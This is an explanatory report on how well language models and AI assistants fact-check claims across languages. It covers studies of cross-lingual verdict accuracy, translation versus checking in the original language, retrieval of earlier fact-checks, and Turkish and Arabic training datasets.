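Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, tested three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, on X-Fact and compared the results by language. The best macro-F1 was 0.34, for Norwegian, from a version of Qwen fine-tuned without any Norwegian examples. Polish and Indonesian reached about 0.31. German ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the model and method, and Spanish was similar. Arabic, Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi stayed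 below 0.13 with every model and method.

Languages with plenty of training text did not always score well. Shcharbakova and colleagues count Arabic, German and Spanish as well represented in the data available for training models, and Indonesian as under-represented. They found official support from the developer to be a better predictor of scores, since Qwen's developers list both Polish and Indonesian among its languages. But Mistral lists Arabic among Nemo's languages, and Nemo still scored poorly in Arabic.

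Scores also varied by script. Languages in the Latin alphabet had the highest median scores for Llama and Qwen, while Hindi and Marathi, which use the Devanagari script, did poorly with all three models. That would put Turkish in the stronger group and Arabic in a weaker one. Shcharbakova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cause is the script itself or a tokeniser that cuts it into too many pieces. Script also overlaps with geography, because most of the Latin-script languages in X-Fact are European.

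Some of the errors were failures to follow instructions rather than errors of judgement. The models were asked for a verdict in English, but Mistral Nemo failed to give a valid one for 767 of the 3,826 claims in the main test, or 20%. Llama failed on 5.9% of the claims, nearly all of them in Georgian or Tamil, and Qwen on only two claims. In 174 cases Nemo answered an Arabic claim in Arabic, and a person reading those answers might have found some of them correct. A newsroom could fix this with a few lines of software, but in a table of scores it looks the same as an inability to judge Arabic claims.

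The results for Polish show why these rankings shouldn't be treated as facts about the languages. Polish was among GPT-3.5's worst languages in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* and among Qwen's best on X-Fact, even though many of the claims in the first study came from the X-Fact dataset. The tasks differed as well as the models. GPT-3.5 chose between two verdicts without evidence, while Qwen chose among seven with evidence. Arabic scores were low in both, but those on X-Fact are no better than random guessing, so they show that these models couldn't do the task in Arabic but not how much harder Arabic is than other languages.

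The other X-Fact study, by Shcharbakova, helps to separate the effect of language from that of publisher. XLM-R, the small model that beat all three larger ones, was trained on claims in 13 languages. Its macro-F1 was 57.7% on new claims from the same languages and websites, 47.6% on claims in the same languages from websites it hadn't seen, and 43.2% on claims in 12 languages it hadn't seen. Changing the publisher lowered the score by about 10 points, and changing the language as well lowered it by only about 4 more, though the comparison is rough because the sets contain different languages. Each fact-checking organisation has its own habits in choosing and rating claims, and a model can learn those habits as if they were part of the task.

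The larger models may have learned even less about weighing evidence. Fine-tuned Qwen scored 16.9% with the claim alone and 15.9% with the evidence added. With the evidence, it was right on 39.5% of the claims, almost exactly the share of training claims labelled "false" (39.4%). A language gap measured on such a model is a poor guide to the gap in a model that uses the evidence.

*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, compares how models handle 4,500 claims in nine languages from six language families. It covers their verdicts, whether they follow instructions, what evidence they generate and how they rate whether claims are worth checking. The researchers found substantial differences between languages, with better results in those that have more resources.

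The differences between languages are summarised with four measures that economists also use for incomes. The standard deviation is how far a language's score typically is from the average, and the coefficient of variation is that distance divided by the average. The Gini coefficient and the Theil index are both zero when all languages score the same and rise as the scores spread out. For three languages with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, the standard deviation is 8.2 points, the coefficient of variation is 0.12 and the Gini coefficient is 0.06.

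These measures make it easy to compare how unevenly models perform across languages. But if accuracy in all three languages dropped to 60%, every measure would fall to zero even though the tool had got worse. A fall in inequality is an improvement only if average accuracy holds up. In the Hong Kong study, both a more restrictive prompt and fine-tuning reduced the disparities. Fine-tuning brought the largest and most consistent improvement across languages, which suggests that it raised accuracy in the weaker ones.

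### Assistants that search the web

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news use a product that can look things up, so they may see different errors than they would from a model that can't. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of such products across languages, reported in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

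They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, which cited nothing or cited a page that didn't support them. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did far worse than the others, with at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. These figures rate whole answers to questions such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", so they aren't comparable with the share of wrong verdicts in the studies above.

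The EBU announced that AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". Problems did appear in every language, but the rates varied widely. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and for accuracy alone from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, samples of that size would usually give results between about 36% and 54%, so chance does not explain the gap between the highest and lowest broadcasters.

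Language is only one possible reason. The EBU cautions that it didn't design the study to compare languages, and that journalists in one newsroom may have been stricter than those in another despite efforts to align their standards. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. This favours organisations with large websites that the assistants can read, whatever language they publish in.

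Answers in other languages were significantly more likely than answers in English to contain no link to a source, a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. For a fact-checker, a missing link matters more than a small difference in accuracy, because an answer without a usable link has to be checked from scratch. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also noticed that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even when it asked for its own reporting.

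Using the same core questions everywhere keeps their difficulty roughly constant, which is an advantage over using fact-checkers' archives. But the questions were about topics that media around the world covered, such as American tariffs, the football World Cup and an earthquake in Myanmar. The gap would probably have been larger for a question about a regional election in Lithuania. Nearly all the languages were also European, and neither Arabic nor Turkish was included.

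In September 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, compared chatbots' answers to questions about US elections in English and Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). ISD's summary of the press coverage, *NBC, NYT, POLITICO and more feature ISD’s report on AI chatbot responses* (2026), describes the answers as often outdated, unclear or inaccurate, and notably worse in Spanish.

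This is striking because Spanish has about as many advantages as a language other than English can have: an enormous amount of text, the Latin alphabet, and tens of millions of speakers in the United States. The subject may have put Spanish at a disadvantage, because election rules differ by state and change often, and officials publish most of the detail in English. A chatbot answering in Spanish may have to find an English page and translate it, or rely on an older page in Spanish. If so, the gap arises in the search for evidence and would remain even if the model's Spanish were perfect.

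For an earlier report, *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Those responses did not necessarily endorse the sources, and the overall figure doesn't show which language fared worst. Still, the result means that web access fills some gaps in a model's memory but makes its answers depend on whatever has been written about the subject.

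### Is the gap closing?

A gap closes only if other languages improve faster than English. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% within months, between its own first round, published in February 2025, and the second round. But the BBC asked its questions in English, and the other broadcasters had no earlier round to compare with, so their results may have improved more, less or not at all.

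Qazi and colleagues tested successive models from one company on the same claims, which allows a rough check on whether the gap is closing. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the difference in certainty rate between English and Hindi shrank from 31 points to 27, but the difference grew from 10 points to 25 for Spanish and from 6 to 15 for Portuguese. The newer model was more cautious overall, and its caution increased more in Spanish and Portuguese than in English. For a Portuguese-language newsroom, GPT-4o was more trustworthy than GPT-3.5, but the share of claims on which it gave a definite verdict fell further behind the share in English.

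The one model in that study built to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, showed the opposite pattern. It had a selective accuracy of 84% and a certainty rate of 72%, so it was accurate without withholding many verdicts. It gave verdicts on 781 of the 1,000 northern claims and 636 of the southern ones, a difference of about 15 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4o. Its accuracy still fell by 6.2% on the southern claims. Qazi and colleagues tested it only with the fact-checker prompt because it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims at November 2024 prices. Reasoning models have since become normal, so this result is probably a better guide to current behaviour than GPT-4o's, though it comes from a single early model.

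The newer assistants also decline less often. They refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions in the EBU study, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Refusals are a narrower category than the hedged answers that Qazi and colleagues labelled "other", so the two rates aren't comparable. Still, if current products answer almost everything, a weakness in Hindi or Arabic that once led them to decline may now lead to confident mistakes. Certainty rates would then rise even though editors were getting more wrong verdicts.

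Some of the measured ability may also be memory. Fact-checks are public, and a model trained on one can repeat its verdict without assessing the claim. If English fact-checks are copied and discussed more widely than Arabic ones, this would raise English scores more. Testing on claims published after a model's training data ends should remove the advantage, but the two large studies got opposite results. Qazi and colleagues tested 2,112 claims from after November 2023 and found lower selective accuracy than on claims from before September 2021. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-4o scored higher on later claims (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), and the difference was larger for GPT-3.5 (79.8% against 66.1%).

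A model can't have more information about events that happened after its training, so the most likely explanation for the improvement is a change in the mix of claims. Qazi and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims in their later set. The other study didn't balance its claims, and most of those from after 2020 came from a different source than the earlier ones. If the later claims were more often plainly false, a model that tends to answer "false" would score better without any new information. The researchers suspect that the models rely partly on tone and plausibility. They also report that the improvement was clearest in high-resource languages, so a gap measured on old claims may understate the gap on new ones.

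The same researchers also found that a high accuracy score can mean little for breaking news. They tested models on 1,970 claims from August 2024 to February 2025 that referred to events after the models' training. GPT-4o judged only 917 of them and was right on 83.5% of those, so it gave a correct verdict on about 39% of all the claims. Any model without access to recent sources is unlikely to do much better, in English or any other language.

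The evidence is mixed for the models on sale in December 2026. Anthropic reports that its best model scores within about 1.5% of its English result on a knowledge exam, even in Yoruba, but three months ago ISD found notably worse election answers in Spanish. Both findings can be true because an exam question includes everything needed to understand it, and its answer rarely changes. Answering a question about where to vote also depends on finding the right page, which may not exist in the language of the question. The part of the gap caused by models reading other languages poorly has probably shrunk a great deal, at least for the most expensive models, but the part caused by missing sources and limited local knowledge has had less reason to shrink.

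This is an inference from tests of other tasks. To confirm it for Arabic or Turkish verdicts, researchers would have to give an older and a newer model the same recent claims and evidence, in English and in the other language, and count both wrong verdicts and unanswered claims.

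## Translating claims into English and finding evidence across languages

Translating a claim into English may help a model that reads the original language poorly, but it may also make an existing source harder to find. Whether translation appears to help can therefore depend on which step of fact-checking researchers tested.

### Who translates the claim

In pre-translation, a separate program such as Google Translate turns the claim into English before the model receives it. In self-translation, the model translates the claim and then fact-checks the English version. With pre-translation, the model receives only the English, so it can't correct an error such as a surname translated as an ordinary noun. A model that translates and fact-checks within one prompt still has access to the original. If it does these steps in separate sessions, it no longer has the original when it fact-checks,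 though its own English wording may be easier for it to interpret.

Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, compared both methods with judging the claim in its original language. They drew 600 claims from X-Fact for each of five language families, covering 15 languages in all. The models chose among five verdicts, from "true" to "false", without any evidence. For self-translation, the model translated and judged in separate sessions. The 2024 model GPT-4o had these accuracies:

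| Claims | Original language | Self-translation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Spanish, French and others) | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Slavic (Polish, Russian, Serbian) | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Turkic (Turkish, Azerbaijani) | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Indo-Aryan (Hindi, Bengali and others) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| Georgian | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that models do better in the original language when it has plenty of training data, and better with translation when it doesn't. The scores are too low to support much of this conclusion. The Turkic and Georgian sets each have 120 claims per verdict, so a program that always gave the same answer would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o's best Turkic result is only 6.5 points above that, and translation raised its Georgian result only to about 20%.

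The Georgian scores without translation may also reflect a fault in the test. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, got 598 of the 600 claims wrong and none right. Giving any single verdict for every claim would have got 120 right, so the scoring probably failed to recognise the model's answers.

Translation also made some small models fail more often to give a usable verdict. On the Turkic claims, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17.7% to 9.8% with self-translation, while the number of claims without a usable verdict rose from 40 to 294. Among the claims it answered, it was right about 19% of the time with either method. The study is now mainly of historical interest, although GPT-4o did better with its own translations than with Google's in all five language families.

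### Greek and Romanian claims with evidence attached

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, November 2026) comes closer to a newsroom's work because it gave the models evidence to read. The claims come from EuroVerdict, a 2025 collection of 1,642 entries in eight European languages that pairs each claim with a fact-checking article and its verdict. Shah used 190 claims in each of four languages: English, German, Greek and Romanian. For each claim, the models read the fact-checkers' own article, after GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict.

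Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, used the evidence to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, which made this a test of pre-translation.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
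| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation closed about half of Llama's gap between Romanian and English and about 70% of its gap between Greek and English. Without translation, Qwen did better than Llama in both languages, and translation closed only about a third of its smaller gaps. Qwen's gain in Greek was 8 claims out of 190, which could be chance. Translation seems to help most when a model is weak in the original language, but this evidence comes from only two models.

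The gains from translation are easier to interpret than the gaps that remain, because the gains compare the same claims before and after translation. Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation, but the English claims used for comparison are different claims with different evidence, and may be easier. Shah describes translating the claims but doesn't mention translating the articles. If the articles stayed in Romanian, translating the claims alone nearly tripled Llama's score, so the model must already have been able to use Romanian evidence.

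A more serious problem with these percentages is that the sample contains no supported claims in any of the four languages. Fact-checkers had refuted 181 of the English claims, 171 of the Romanian, 161 of the Greek and 109 of the German, and the rest had insufficient or conflicting evidence. According to Shah, accuracy covers only the refuted claims and only "refuted" counted as a correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%.

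The table therefore shows how often each model answered "refuted". Llama may have misinterpreted the Romanian claims, or it may have interpreted them correctly but tended to answer "not enough evidence" when uncertain. Translation may have made it more accurate, or only more likely to answer "refuted". The test also can't show whether translation leads a model to reject true claims, which could harm a newsroom as much as accepting false ones.

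The German figures raise another doubt. Llama's 70.5% is 134 out of 190, but only 109 of the German claims were labelled "refuted". The other percentages also match whole numbers of claims out of 190. Either Shah also scored the claims with other labels, or some wrong answers of "refuted" counted as correct. This matters much less for Romanian, where only 19 claims had another label.

### When the evidence is damaged

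Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways, each at two levels of severity that affected 40% or 70% of the sentences concerned:

- deleting sentences at random
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language
- changing details in the sentences most similar to the claim

Changing details did the most harm. Llama's English score fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the lower level and 16.8% at the higher one. In German it fell from 70.5% to 30.5% and 24.2%. Unrelated sentences did the least harm, reducing the German score only to 66.8% at the lower level. Random deletion reduced it to 49.5%.

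Some of these drops, which Shah treats as failures, are what a good fact-checking model should produce. Once the most relevant sentences are gone, "not enough evidence" is often the right answer. A model should also change its verdict when the evidence changes. Llama met that standard, but the fine-tuned version of Qwen seemed not to on X-Fact, where adding evidence made almost no difference. Newsrooms still face a risk, because one page with altered details can reverse a verdict.

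Llama's lead in English over Romanian was 62 points with intact evidence but at most 17 with the most heavily edited evidence, which reduced its English score to 16.8%. Shah's statement that the gap between high- and low-resource languages widens as the damage gets worse therefore can't be true of Llama at that level of editing. Llama also did slightly better on Romanian claims with intact evidence than on English claims with heavily edited evidence. A newsroom that translates everything into English but searches carelessly could end up worse off than one that searches carefully without translating.

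### Matching a claim with a fact-check in another language

Systems that match new posts to existing fact-checks usually work in two stages. First, a search program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It ranks the stored fact-checks by their similarity to the post, and a language model then removes any top results about a different claim. Neither stage strictly needs translation. For example, a multilingual embedding can place an Arabic sentence close to a French one with the same meaning.

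*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* tests the second stage. Six people labelled 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks as relevant or irrelevant, and found 16% of them relevant. In half of the pairs the post and the fact-check were in the same language. The 20 languages include Arabic but not Turkish. Seven openly available models from 2024 or earlier then judged the pairs in the original languages and in English translations from Google. These are their average macro-F1 scores:

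| Models | Same language, original | Same language, translated | Different languages, original | Different languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four large models (70 to 123 billion parameters) | 74.1 | 76.9 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Three small models (7 to 8 billion) | 66.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 65.9 |

Translation helped on average, especially with small models, but it mostly helped weak set-ups. Llama 3.1 70B, when its prompt included worked examples, rose from 60.6 to 77.0 with translation on pairs in the same language. The best score on those pairs was 83.2 without translation, from Cohere's Command R+, and 82.0 with it. On pairs in different languages, the best scores were 80.5 without translation and 78.1 with it. A newsroom that has chosen a good model and tested its prompt may get slightly worse results by translating.

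The researchers also tried self-translation, telling the models to translate both texts into English before deciding. With this prompt, the small models averaged 68.1 on pairs in the same language, compared with 74.1 when told to think step by step. Some differences between languages persisted even after Google had translated everything into English. Those differences must come at least partly from the posts themselves, such as their topics, and translation cannot remove them.

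The most common mistake, accounting for about 65% of the errors that the researchers examined by hand, was matching a post with a fact-check that covered the same topic but not the same claim. For example, a post about vaccine side effects might be matched with a fact-check about vaccine ingredients, which doesn't show whether the post is true.

### English instructions without translation

A newsroom can also keep the claim in its original language and use English only for the instructions to the model. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou et al., 2026) reused the 16,000 pairs to compare English instructions with instructions in the language of the texts. The paper tested for language bias, which it defines as systematic differences in a model's performance between languages.

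The study tested six models, four of them from 2025. On pairs in the same language, when the prompt was only a question, asking it in the local language instead of English lowered average macro-F1 by 4.0 points. When the prompt also described the task, using the local language raised the score by 2.0 points. Poor results in a local language may therefore come partly from prompts with too little explanation of the task.

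The best model, Qwen3 14B, averaged 85.2 with English instructions to reason step by step. It scored 89.7 in Arabic, higher than its 84.5 in English. In Burmese it scored 86.2, but its score fell by 26 points when the instructions were also in Burmese. These results suggest that a fairly small model from 2025 can read Arabic posts well enough to match them with Arabic fact-checks without translation.

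Matching across languages was harder. With the same instructions, Qwen3 14B averaged 78.2 on 20 language pairs. Averaging the published scores gives 84.1 for the nine pairs in which the post or the fact-check was in English, and 73.4 for the other eleven, such as Arabic posts with French fact-checks (74.5). The pairs may differ in difficulty, but a gap of more than 10 points is a reason to try translating into English when neither text is in English.

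### Retrieval bias

All these scores depend on whether the search program found the right fact-check. Vykopal and colleagues tested that stage separately on 1,239 pairs of posts and fact-checks. The better of two search programs, Multilingual E5, ranked a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of posts, in the top five for 74.4% and in the top 20 for 88.5%. A fact-checker who read only the first result would miss a correct fact-check for most posts, and one who read all 20 would still find none for about one post in nine.

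Some of the errors fit what Vykopal and colleagues call retrieval bias, the tendency to return certain fact-checks far more often than others, whether or not they are relevant. COVID-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23.0% of the posts, but of 49.5% of the fact-checks that the program returned and 44.8% of its wrong first results. Politics was the subject of 22.4% of the posts but 8.7% of the returned fact-checks. Part of the imbalance may come from the archive, since a collection with many fact-checks about COVID-19 offers more chances to return one.

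The program ranked a fragment of computer code, stored by mistake as a claim, first for 12 posts and in the top 20 results for 159. Cleaning the archive would remove such entries, and a language model can filter out some of the other mistakes. The share of posts with a correct first result rose to 63.1% when Qwen3 8B checked the results for relevance, but stayed practically unchanged, at 38.9%, when Llama 3.1 8B did.

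Retrieval bias is a particular problem for local claims. An archive may hold only one fact-check relevant to a rumour about a town council, which has to be found among hundreds about subjects discussed worldwide. Translation could make it harder to find by replacing a distinctive local word with a general one.

### Looking for evidence that nobody has collected

If no one has checked a claim before, the system has to find original evidence. In *CONCRETE*, Huang, Zhai and Ji (2022) built an early program that searches for evidence across languages without translating the claim. They trained it by translating BBC article headlines into other languages and having it find the passage each headline belonged to. The finished program searched 347,557 BBC passages in seven languages, including Arabic.

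CONCRETE was tested on X-Fact claims in languages that the verdict model hadn't seen in training. Macro-F1 was 19.8% with CONCRETE and 17.3% with no evidence. Translating all the claims and passages into English before searching gave 15.0%, which is worse than not searching. All three scores are very low, and translation programs have improved since 2022, so the result is weak evidence about tools now on sale.

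Huang and colleagues examined 50 errors and found that the most common cause was a lack of evidence in the collection of BBC articles, usually for claims about a particular country. One example was a claim in Norwegian that a man with three wives had received three apartments in Sweden. Better search methods cannot help check such a claim if the BBC never reported on it.

### One Turkish claim, two routes

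Suppose someone in a Turkish town posts this, without capitals or punctuation: *başkan çamlıktaki parkı yeğenine peşkeş çekmiş*. A neighbour would understand it as "They say the mayor has handed the park in Çamlık to a niece or nephew." The idiom *peşkeş çekmek* means to give away something that isn't yours to give. The only evidence is a council notice and a report in the local paper, both in Turkish. They show that the council rented out only the park's tea garden, to a company whose owner is not related to the mayor, so the verdict should be "refuted".

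A translation program might turn the post into "The president gifted the park in the pine grove to his nephew." Most of these choices are reasonable when the program has only one sentence to work from, but together they describe a different event from the one in the post.

| Turkish | Possible translation | Meaning in the post |
|---|---|---|
| *başkan* | the president | the mayor |
| *çamlıktaki* | in the pine grove | in Çamlık, a neighbourhood |
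| *yeğenine* | to his nephew | to a niece or nephew of the mayor, who may be a woman |
| *peşkeş çekmiş* | gifted | has improperly given away, or so people say |

An English search for this sentence would probably miss both documents. If the search found nothing, the model should return "not enough evidence", which is wrong but harmless. But the search could also find a fact-check about a head of state and his nephew, and the model could treat it as a match and adopt its verdict. Even if that verdict happened to be "refuted", the justification would be about the wrong person. The translation also turns hearsay into a plain statement, and an accusation of misconduct into a description of generosity.

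A search with the original Turkish words is much more likely to find the local report. The model then has to interpret the formal language of the notice, in which *çay bahçesinin kiraya verilmesi* means "the renting out of the tea garden", and distinguish this from giving away a park. A model with weak Turkish may fail at this step. Translating both the claim and the notice into English makes the comparison easier for the model and lets an editor who doesn't read Turkish follow it. The notice also makes clear that *başkan* means the mayor.

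A strong current model might translate the post correctly at the first attempt, especially if given the town the post came from. Much of the problem is missing context, which fluency in Turkish cannot fully replace. A newsroom can reduce the problem by sending the town and date with the post, keeping names in their original spelling and storing the Turkish text next to the English.

### How far to rely on English

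The evidence supports using translation to help weak models with the matching and verdict steps. It gives little reason to search in English for evidence about a Turkish town, and none of these studies tests such a search with current tools. The safest default is to search in the claim's original language, add an English search when the subject is international, and translate the claim and the evidence together if the model needs help comparing them.

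None of these experiments included the leading models available in December 2026. Translating claims helped least with the models and prompts that already worked well, so it would probably help the leading models little. It may still help a newsroom that uses a cheap model in Amharic or Pashto a lot, but the experiments didn't cover these languages either, and translation programs may handle them poorly.

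A newsroom could find out by running 200 recent local claims, including some known to be true, through both routes and having someone who reads the language check the results. After that, it could keep using both routes and send a claim to that person whenever the verdicts differ, which would help a small staff decide what to check first. Matching verdicts could still be wrong, since both routes may rely on the same misleading page.

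## Training on local data: Turkish and Arabic fact-checking

A newsroom can avoid translation by training a model on fact-checks in its own language. Such a model often scores well on other fact-checks from the same archive, but it could do so by recognising how false claims in that archive are usually worded, without having learned to check them. Two Turkish datasets help distinguish between these explanations.

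### A few hundred Turkish claims

In *Cross-Lingual Learning vs. Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Cekinel, Karagoz and Coltekin (2024) introduced FCTR, a collection of 3,238 claims from 2016 to 2023, gathered from the Turkish fact-checking organisations Teyit, Doğruluk Payı and Doğrula. The fact-checkers had rated 2,780 of the claims false, only 203 true, and the rest in between or unproven. To make a usable test, the researchers created two sets, each with all 203 true claims and a random sample of false ones, 297 in one set and 797 in the other.

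They wanted to know whether English fact-checks could stand in for Turkish ones. They trained the 2023 model Llama 2 on true and false claims from the American site Snopes and tested it on Turkish claims. Then they trained it on Turkish claims instead. For comparison, they also trained a much older kind of program that only counts words and short phrases. Except in the last row of the table, the models saw the claim and no evidence. These are the best macro-F1 scores for each method:

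| Program and training data | 500-claim set | 1,000-claim set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English claims, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.585 | 0.560 |
| Llama 2, English claims, with the Turkish test claims translated into English | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| Llama 2, English claims translated into Turkish | 0.553 | 0.556 |
| Llama 2, Turkish claims | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Word-counting program, Turkish claims | 0.714 | 0.671 |
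| Llama 2, Turkish claims with the fact-checkers' summaries | 0.890 | 0.828 |

Cekinel and colleagues conclude that Turkish still needs native data, and that even a small amount works better than transfer from English. Their scores support this only when the Turkish training set is large enough. The smallest Llama 2 scored between 0.566 and 0.576 after training on 50, 100 or 200 Turkish claims, no better than the 0.577 it scored with English training and a few examples in the prompt. With 300 Turkish claims, it scored 0.649. On the larger set, the best Llama 2 result came from training on English claims first and then on Turkish ones.

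The test sets were also very small. Each held a tenth of the claims (50 or 100), about 20 of them true. When the researchers raised the number of training claims from 300 to 400, one verdict changed, and macro-F1 fell from 0.649 to 0.632. At that rate, about four claims separate Turkish training from the best transfer result on the smaller set. The larger set shows a difference in the same direction, but it draws on the same 203 true claims, so it isn't independent confirmation.

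The word-counting program beat every version of Llama 2 on Turkish claims, although on English claims from Snopes it scored 0.695, far below the largest Llama 2 at 0.826. The program has no knowledge of the world, so the wording and subject of a Turkish claim must indicate a good deal about its label. Llama 2's Turkish was limited, and it had trouble using even these clues.

The evidence behind the scores of 0.890 and 0.828 was a summary that the fact-checkers had written to explain their verdict. The scores therefore mostly show that a model can recognise a conclusion someone else has reached. They do not show that evidence would solve the problem for a newsroom, which has no such summary when it checks a new claim.

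### Turkish videos and the claim-only test

*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (Açıl, 2026), a master's project, tested the suspicion about wording directly. It introduces TeViD, a set of 2,097 claims about videos. Of these, 1,151 come from Teyit, 731 are translated from Snopes, and 215 are true claims that a language model wrote to go with real news footage.

Açıl compared two systems built on the same small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B from 2024. In both, another model writes a paragraph describing eight frames of each video and a speech recognition program transcribes the sound, so Qwen works only with text.

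The web-searching system was not trained on fact-checks. It generates questions about the claim, such as where or when the event happened, and searches for answers in Turkish and English. It blocks fact-checking sites so that it can't copy a published verdict. After at most three rounds, it produces a verdict and a written rationale.

The fine-tuned system can't search. It reads the claim and the video's title, date, description and transcript, then answers "true" or "false". Açıl tested it on 358 Teyit claims, 124 of which were true. In each of five rounds, Açıl trained the system on 286 claims and tested it on the remaining fifth, so every claim was judged by a version that hadn't trained on it.

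| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | True claims recognised, out of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without training or search | 69.0% | 0.611 | 43 |
| Qwen with web search | 68.9% | 0.651 | 64 |
| Qwen with web search, minus one check | 70.9% | 0.694 | 88 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 76.0% | 0.729 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, claim only | 74.9% | 0.721 | 78 |

The fine-tuned model did clearly better than the one that searched. It alone was right on 62 claims, compared with 37 for the searching model, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The video's description, transcript, title and date contributed almost nothing to this result. When Açıl blanked them out in both training and testing, leaving only the claim, macro-F1 fell from 0.729 to 0.721.

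Without those, the model has nothing to check the claim against. It might have learned some answers in its original training, but the version without fine-tuning had the same training and scored only 0.611, even when given all the texts. The 286 claims about other videos can't supply the facts about a new one either. The most plausible explanation, and the one Açıl gives, is that fine-tuning taught the model how true and false claims are usually written.

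A model can easily learn from the phrasing of these claims because they don't read like posts. One true claim in the test is *Çin'de binanın içinden tren hattı geçtiği iddiası*, "the claim that a railway line passes through a building in China". Someone sharing the video would be unlikely to write "the claim that". This is a fact-checker's phrasing, and whoever wrote it may already have known the verdict. A model that has learned from such phrasing will have much less information to use when a reader forwards the original post.

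The web search did less badly than its macro-F1 of 0.651 suggests. A check for contradictions between the claim and the footage made the system reject many true claims because the video didn't show the point at issue. Without that check, the system recognised 88 true claims, more than the fine-tuned model, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.694. The increase could be due to chance, since removing the check corrected 47 verdicts but made 40 correct ones wrong.

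Its mistakes also look fixable. It accepted a false claim that footage of a flood was recent, even though it had found evidence dating the flood to 2019. It also rejected the claim about the railway after finding a page that confirmed it. In both cases the search found the right evidence, but the small model failed to use it. A stronger model should do better at that, but stronger reasoning would not fix a system that judges claims by their wording alone, because the wording is not evidence of whether a claim is true.

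The fine-tuned model's score also depends on the mix of claims. In the test, 35% of claims were true, compared with 11% of the 1,151 Teyit claims in the full dataset. If the model classified claims with each label as accurately as it did in the test, it would mark about 243 of the Teyit claims as true and be right on only 76 of them (31%), so an editor could not rely on its "true" label to clear a claim for publication.

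### When more training data does harm

Açıl also added the 731 translated Snopes claims to the 286 Teyit claims used for training, with almost no effect on macro-F1, which was 0.726. This matches the weak results for translated training data in FCTR. Adding all the other data as well lowered macro-F1 to 0.647, and the model recognised only 38 of the 124 true claims, half as many as before.

The extra material added 792 Teyit claims, all false, and the 215 claims written for news footage, all true. Only about 9% of the Teyit claims in the combined training data were true, so the model could do well in training by answering "false" whenever a claim sounded like one from Teyit. All the true claims in the test were from Teyit, and the model labelled most of them false.

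Part of the drop occurred because the model went through each example fewer times when there were more of them. But with similarly brief training on the 286 claims alone, it still recognised 65 true claims, far more than the 38 it recognised with the added examples. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 74.9%, because gains on false claims offset much of the loss on true ones. A newsroom that adds its whole archive to the training data and tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a similar drop in the number of true claims recognised.

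Neither system gives a Turkish editor a usable explanation. The fine-tuned model writes no explanations. Of the 358 explanations from the web-searching system, 290 were not in Turkish, and only 56 cited the evidence the system had gathered. A current general model would probably write in Turkish if instructed to, but the missing citations are the more serious fault.

### What the Arabic tests measure

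Arabic has more fact-checking data than these Turkish collections, but the tests measure quite different abilities. Some of the early data came from translation, including American political debates that CheckThat!, a yearly competition in automated fact-checking, translated into Arabic for its 2018 round. *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus* (2018) criticises translated datasets as unnatural and introduces one of claims first made in Arabic about the Arab world.

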